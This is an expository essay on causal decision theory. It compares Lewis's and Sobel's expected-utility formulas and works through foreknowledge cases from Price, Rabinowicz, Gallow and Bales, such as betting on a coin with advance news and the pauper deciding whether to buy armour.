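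The later paper *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* adopts Lewis's framework because it brings causation into decision theory without requiring any particular analysis of causation. This flexibility works well in the coin example, where the coin's fairness is outside the agent's influence, so a single hypothesis covers all three worlds and the bet is worth $0.50.

It works less well for the wine. If both acts are to have a value, every hypothesis must contain a world where the collector opens the bottle. In the original table there is only one such world, so there can be only one hypothesis, containing all three worlds. Lewis's formula then gives:

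U(open) = 6

U(keep) = (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.75 ≈ 6.67

These are the news values of the two acts. Lewis's formula now recommends keeping the bottle, while Sobel's recommends opening it. Her credence that the cork is sound is 0.5, but it rises to two thirds conditional on her keeping the bottle, and because there is only one hypothesis, Lewis's formula counts that rise in favor of keeping it. So a defender who relies on primitive hypotheses must still explain why the three-world table misdescribes the decision, and the argument for a fourth world is the obvious place to look for an explanation.

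### Listwa's argument from faulty signals

Listwa built on Rabinowicz's approach with a new counterexample, the Faulty Signal Problem. He argues that it shows Lewis's theory gives no recommendation in a broader class of decisions than Rabinowicz had recognised, in particular those with what he calls "counterfactual asymmetries". The wine example is not Listwa's, but it is literally asymmetric, because opening the bottle leads from w1 to w2 and keeping it does not lead back to w1. It also shows why the wider class matters, since a defender of Lewis can answer the coin example by moving to chances at the time of choice but cannot answer the wine example that way.

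In *The Faulty Signal Problem*, Listwa traces these failures to a substantive difference between two ideas of deliberation. Lewis's formula uses conditional credences to revise the agent's beliefs, as evidential decision theory does. Listwa thinks both theories therefore treat her as an "evidence-maker", someone whose acts produce evidence. Sobel's formula uses imaging. Listwa thinks deliberation requires supposing an act in a way that respects the agent's views about causes, and he takes imaging to express this kind of supposition. He concludes that a genuinely causal decision theory needs imaging.

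The examples give this some support. The collector can suppose that she opens the bottle at w1, but she could not learn it, because the hypothesis true at w1 rules it out. Sobel's formula uses only the supposition, while Lewis's depends on what she should believe on learning that she has opened the bottle and that the hypothesis is true, and there is no answer to that. Further support comes from two of the repairs, rescaling the weights and merging the hypotheses, which turned Lewis's formula into news value.

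But the charge applies to only part of the formula. Lewis uses conditional credence within each hypothesis but does not change the credences in the hypotheses. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* describes theories like his as using "imaging relative to K", a way of supposing an act that differs from conditionalising on it. In the case of the friend with two coins, the agent's credence in heads conditional on betting is 0.42, but Lewis's formula gives heads a weight of only 0.3, as Sobel's does. An agent who followed Lewis's formula would decline that bet and take both of Newcomb's boxes, unlike an agent who chose acts for their value as evidence.

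Listwa's claim that causal decision theory needs imaging therefore depends on whether decisions like the collector's are real decisions. If they are, Lewis's formula needs something like Sobel's images to handle them. If they always leave out a possible world, conditional credence within each hypothesis is enough. Rabinowicz did not treat the narrower scope of Lewis's theory as decisive against it. In the 2010 obituary, he called Sobel's version "unsurpassed", but placed it "on a par with" the work of Lewis, Skyrms, Gibbard and Harper, and Joyce.

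## Decisions made with advance news of a chance event

When an agent has advance news of a chance event, Lewis's and Sobel's formulas can give an act different values, whereas in the wine example Lewis's formula gave one of the acts no value. The formulas agreed on the coin bets because the agent's credences matched the coin's chances. But someone with reliable advance news of how a coin will land has good reason to let her credences differ from its chances.

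### The exception Lewis allowed

Lewis noticed this gap when he first presented his theory. In 1981 he argued that Sobel's theory is equivalent to his own, given an assumption that Sobel had reservations about. Lewis replied that those reservations concerned only agents who believe they might know in advance how a chance event will turn out. Price quotes him as having "no firm views" about such cases, which he thought "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". He set them aside and claimed that the two theories are equivalent in all other cases.

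Lewis was still unsure when he wrote to Rabinowicz in 1982. He found it "completely unclear what conduct would be rational" for an agent with advance news of a chance event. Perhaps, he added, the distinction between rational and irrational conduct presupposes something that fails here. If so, a disagreement between his formula and Sobel's over foreknowledge would not count against either formula, because there would be no right answer.

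Lewis left open what an agent with advance news of a chance event should do, but he had a firm view about what she should believe. The Principal Principle makes an exception for inadmissible evidence, and he thought an agent with such evidence should base her beliefs on it. Suppose she knows that a coin is fair and also that it will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. Lewis called it an "obvious blunder" to conclude that her credence in heads on the next toss should be one half.

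Foreknowledge of this kind may be impossible. The philosopher Jack Spencer has argued that it is, partly to protect causal decision theory from cases he regards as counterexamples. But as Ned Hall pointed out, the problem arises even without a working crystal ball, as long as the agent has reasonable grounds for thinking she has one, such as a long record of correct forecasts.

### Price's coin game

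Price turned the question into a betting game. The agent may bet on either side of a fair coin, and the bets cost nothing:

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

An informant she trusts completely then tells her that the coin really is fair, but that it lands tails about 99% of the time when she bets and about half the time when she doesn't.

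Weighting the payoffs by the coin's chances when she chooses gives:

U(heads) = 0.5 × $100 = $50

U(tails) = 0.5 × $50 = $25

These are the values from Sobel's formula with uncentred images, and the informant's news makes no difference to them.

Lewis's formula gives a different result if V is computed from the agent's credences, as its definition requires. There is only one dependency hypothesis, that the coin is fair whatever she does. The value of each bet is therefore its news value given that hypothesis:

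U(heads) = 0.01 × $100 = $1

U(tails) = 0.99 × $50 = $49.50

Price finds that Lewis's text can be read either way. The definition of V favours credences, but Lewis wanted to exclude an act's value as news from the calculation, and with credences his formula would measure only that value in this case. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow takes Lewis in effect to be weighting outcomes by their chances at the time of choice. However, Gallow's step from credences to chances relies on the Principal Principle, which no longer applies once the agent has inadmissible evidence.

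Acting on the first pair of values leads to terrible results. Someone who always bets on heads will average about $1 a game, while someone who always bets on tails will average about $49.50. A two-boxer cannot make the usual reply that the poorer player chose better from the options available. As Price notes, nobody can tell a person who bet on tails and won that she would have done better with heads, since she would have got nothing.

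### Centred chances

In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz argues for replacing the ordinary chances in the utility calculation with *centred chances*, which depend on what happens after the choice as well as before it. Suppose a driver takes a quiet road and a tree falls on the car, though the chance of this was tiny when the driver set out. Taking that road could still have a high utility at the actual world if calculated with ordinary chances, but its utility there is negative with centred chances, because the tree did fall and so the centred chance of its falling, given that the driver took the road, was one.

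The *expected* utility of taking the road can still be high, since the driver gave very little credence to worlds where the tree falls. For an agent without foreknowledge, the difference centring makes usually averages out, as it did in the earlier coin bet, which was worth $0.50 with or without centring. Rabinowicz accepts that his theory gives different advice only in "some rather peculiar cases", and recommends it mainly because he finds it philosophically more satisfactory. He also admits that centred chances are hard to define precisely, though he thinks the idea can be made intuitively clear.

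Foreknowledge is one of the peculiar cases. The informant's news shifts the agent's credence from worlds where the coin lands heads to worlds where it lands tails. This shift does not affect the value of a bet on heads if chances are ordinary, because the bet then has the same utility, $50, at all these worlds. But if chances are centred, a bet on heads that she actually makes is worth $100 at a heads world and nothing at a tails world.

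However, centring alone does not settle which bet the agent should make. It fixes the result of the bet she actually makes, but if she bets on tails and the coin lands tails, it doesn't fix how the coin would have landed if she had bet on heads. Suppose heads and tails would then have been equally likely. An agent who is certain that she will bet on tails would value that bet at $49.50 and a bet on heads at $50. The theory would therefore imply that she should switch to heads, even though that bet nearly always loses.

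The natural answer is that the coin would have landed the same way, because her bet doesn't affect it. Gallow makes this a separate requirement: imaging on an act must preserve every fact that is causally independent of the choice. He motivates it with an observation credited to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. If you refuse a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, it seems certain, not just 50% likely, that you would have won had you taken the bet. Gallow says that neither Lewis nor Sobel nor Rabinowicz had explicitly discussed the requirement.

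With the coin held fixed, a bet on heads is worth $100 times the agent's credence in heads, and a bet on tails is worth $50 times her credence in tails. If she is sure to bet, the bets are worth $1 and $49.50, and Lewis's formula gives the same values when V is computed from credences.

Now suppose that she may also decline to bet. Let p be her credence that she will decline, in which case the coin is equally likely to land either way. Then:

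P(heads) = (1 − p) × 0.01 + p × 0.5 = 0.01 + 0.49p

A bet on tails is worth more as long as P(heads) is below one third, which means that p must be below about 0.66.

| Credence that she will decline | Value of betting on heads | Value of betting on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $49.50 |
| 0.5 | $25.50 | $37.25 |
| 0.8 | $40.20 | $29.90 |

At p = 0.8 the three calculations give different pairs of values. The calculation with ordinary chances still gives $50 and $25. Lewis's formula with credences still gives $1 and $49.50, since it uses only worlds where she makes the bet being evaluated.

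The calculation favours heads for an agent who will probably decline. This may look odd, but the recommendation would change as she deliberated. Both bets are free and neither can lose her money, so she has no reason to decline. As she makes up her mind to bet, p falls and the calculation comes to favour tails.

### Price's charge against Lewis

To argue that Lewis's views conflict, Price compares the version of the game where the agent must bet with the version where she may decline. If she must bet, the informant's news gives her an unconditional credence of 0.01 in heads, and Lewis can recommend tails. If she may decline, the news gives her only a credence in heads conditional on her betting, but Lewis insisted on unconditional credences in dependency hypotheses. Price first takes these hypotheses to be that the coin lands heads and that it lands tails, and concludes that Lewis must give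 each a credence of one half and recommend heads.

That leaves Lewis with three unattractive options. If he recommends heads in both versions, he ignores evidence he thought a rational agent should follow. If he recommends tails in both, he seems to violate his own decision theory. If he recommends tails when she must bet but heads when she may decline, then adding an option that nobody should want reverses her preference between the other two.

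The weak step is assigning her a credence of one half in heads. Her unconditional credence in heads is 0.01 + 0.49p, where p is her credence that she will decline, so it is one half only if she is certain she will decline. An agent who intends to take the free money has a p close to zero, so she can bet on tails in both versions while still using unconditional credences. This defends causal decision theory better than it defends Lewis, because his official hypotheses are about the coin's chances, not how it lands. With those hypotheses, it is still unclear how to compute V.

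Price has a second game that makes the question harder to avoid. The agent may take an opaque box, with or without an extra $1,000. Tomorrow the opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin tossed at midnight lands tails, and nothing if it lands heads. The informant reports that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both. If q is her overall credence in tails, the calculations give:

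| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chances | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Lewis's formula, V from credences | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Centred chances, coin held fixed | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

If V comes from credences, Lewis's formula recommends taking one box. This is awkward for a committed two-boxer, because the case differs from Newcomb's problem only in replacing the prediction before the choice with a coin toss after it. If V comes from chances, the formula recommends taking both boxes, but it also recommends the disastrous bet on heads in the earlier game. So neither reading lets Lewis recommend both boxes in this case and tails in the earlier game.

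Price anticipates that a causal decision theorist might want to defend that pair of answers, and says they would still have to explain how to formulate a theory that gives both. Centred chances give both answers, but only if the coin's result is held fixed and the agent expects to bet in the first game. If the result is not held fixed, and an act she doesn't choose would leave heads and tails equally likely, centred chances put one box ahead by $489,000.

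Price would rather revise the idea of causation. He borrows from Hall, who treats chance as an expert on what to believe given the evidence. On Hall's view, if the informant's news should change the agent's credence in tails, then the relevant chance isn't really one half. Price proposes treating causation the same way. Roughly, an outcome causally depends on an act if an agent who is expert at judging the relevance of evidence would treat the act as evidence about the outcome when deciding whether to act. On this view, taking one box does make tails more likely, and causal and evidential decision theory both recommend it.

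Price accepts that, by the same standard, an agent who takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem influences a prediction that somebody has already made. But he denies that the proposal also implies that smokers should quit to avoid having a gene, because a person who knows her own inclinations should not treat her decision as further evidence about her genes.

Price has a fallback argument for readers who keep the ordinary notion of causation. He argues that since Lewis let belief follow the evidence when evidence and chance conflict, he should also let choice follow the evidence when evidence and causation conflict. But belief and choice serve different purposes. An agent who expects tails is trying to be right about the coin, and she can be right even though she has no influence on how it lands. The exception for inadmissible evidence concerns only belief, so a two-boxer can accept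 it without giving up any claim about what acts accomplish.

### A prophecy of survival

Holding the coin's outcome fixed is easy to justify when a bet makes no difference to the toss, but it doesn't help when the act changes the chances. Gallow calls one such case the Pauper's Problem, and Lewis and Rabinowicz both discussed some form of it. A pauper must go into battle tomorrow. She can spend her life savings on armour, which would raise her chance of survival from 10% to 90%. Before she decides, an oracle with news from the future tells her that she will survive.

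Gallow gives surviving with her savings a value of 11, surviving without them 10, dying with them 1, and dying without them 0. Let c be her credence that she will buy the armour. The calculations give:

| | Buy armour | Keep savings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chances | 9 | 2 |
| Lewis's formula, V from credences | 10 | 11 |
| Centred chances | 9 + c | 11 − 9c |

If we use ordinary chances, which leave out the prophecy, buying the armour is better by a wide margin. Lewis's formula, with V computed from credences, treats her survival as certain whether or not she buys it, and so favours saving the money. With centred chances, the advice depends on what she expects to do. She should buy the armour if c is above one fifth and keep her savings if it is below.

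Whichever act she chooses, she can correctly regard it as the better one, because how the two acts compare depends on which she will actually choose. If she buys the armour and survives, it probably saved her, since she would have had only a 10% chance of surviving without it. If she goes without the armour and survives, buying it would have cost her everything she owned and exposed her to a 10% risk of death for nothing.

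In a 2016 paper named after this case, Bales argues that such decisions don't defeat causal decision theory, because some versions of it handle them appropriately. Gallow summarises the argument as saying that one can get whichever verdict one prefers by choosing different images. Bales also thinks these cases give us reason to prefer Rabinowicz's version.

Gallow replies that we can't choose images just to get the right answer about armour, since the same images have to work in other cases. He says that Bales's two versions with a decisive verdict each violate either centring or the rule about causally independent facts. He tests such violations on a simpler bet, which costs $50 and returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, when the oracle has said that it will land tails. With ordinary chances, the bet's expected value is $25, which favours betting. With centring alone, the value is $25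 − $75c, where c is now her credence that she will bet, so betting is still favoured whenever c is below one third. The bet has its obvious value, a loss of $50, only when the coin's result is also held fixed.

A second test shows why Gallow also wants centring. The agent must flip one of two coins. The black coin has a two-thirds chance of heads, and flipping it wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin has a two-thirds chance of tails, and no money depends on how it lands. The oracle says that the coin she flips will land tails. Without centring, flipping black is worth $30 whatever she expects to do, even if she is certain that she will flip it and lose $90. With centring, it is worth $30 − $120c, where c is her credence that she will flip black, so its value falls as she becomes more confident that she will flip it.

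### Is the problem new?

Gallow considers it a defect in causal decision theory that its advice shifts with the agent's predictions about herself, but he argues that foreknowledge didn't create this defect. In a case that Gibbard and Harper described in 1978, a traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, knowing that Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted she would choose. The more she expects to go to one city, the better the other looks. The case of the two coins has the same structure. In the pauper's decision, an option looks better the more the agent expects to choose it. Gallow compares this to a case where a fairy godmother leaves a cake in the city where she predicts the traveller will go.

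He is also suspicious of the argument that the pauper needn't buy armour because she will survive anyway. She knows that she will survive, but not that she would survive *whatever she did*, and the latter is probably false if she is in fact going to buy the armour. She can still influence the outcome even though the prophecy has made her certain of it.

In another of Gallow's cases, the prophecy has the opposite effect and makes an agent seem to have influence that she lacks. On Christmas Eve there are two wrapped gifts, one for the agent and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. The agent has a sticker to put on either gift, and the oracle tells her that the gift she puts it on contains the toy. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a decision theory on which she should put the sticker on her own gift if she wants the toy. Gallow thinks she has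 no reason to prefer either gift, because the sticker doesn't move the toy. A friend who could see through the wrapping would think she was wasting her money if she paid to place the sticker.

This argument will convince only readers who already take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Anyone inclined to take only one box there will have the same inclination here. That is in a way Gallow's point, that this is the same disagreement as the one over Newcomb's problem.

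Gallow defends causal decision theory as a family, but not every version of it. He says that Lewis's version may still face new problems from foreknowledge. Lewis also could not easily adopt the images that Gallow recommends. Lewis rejected centring in 1986, and explained that accepting it would mean giving up his formulation in terms of dependency hypotheses. Gallow finds no independent reason in Lewis's work to prefer that formulation to Sobel's.
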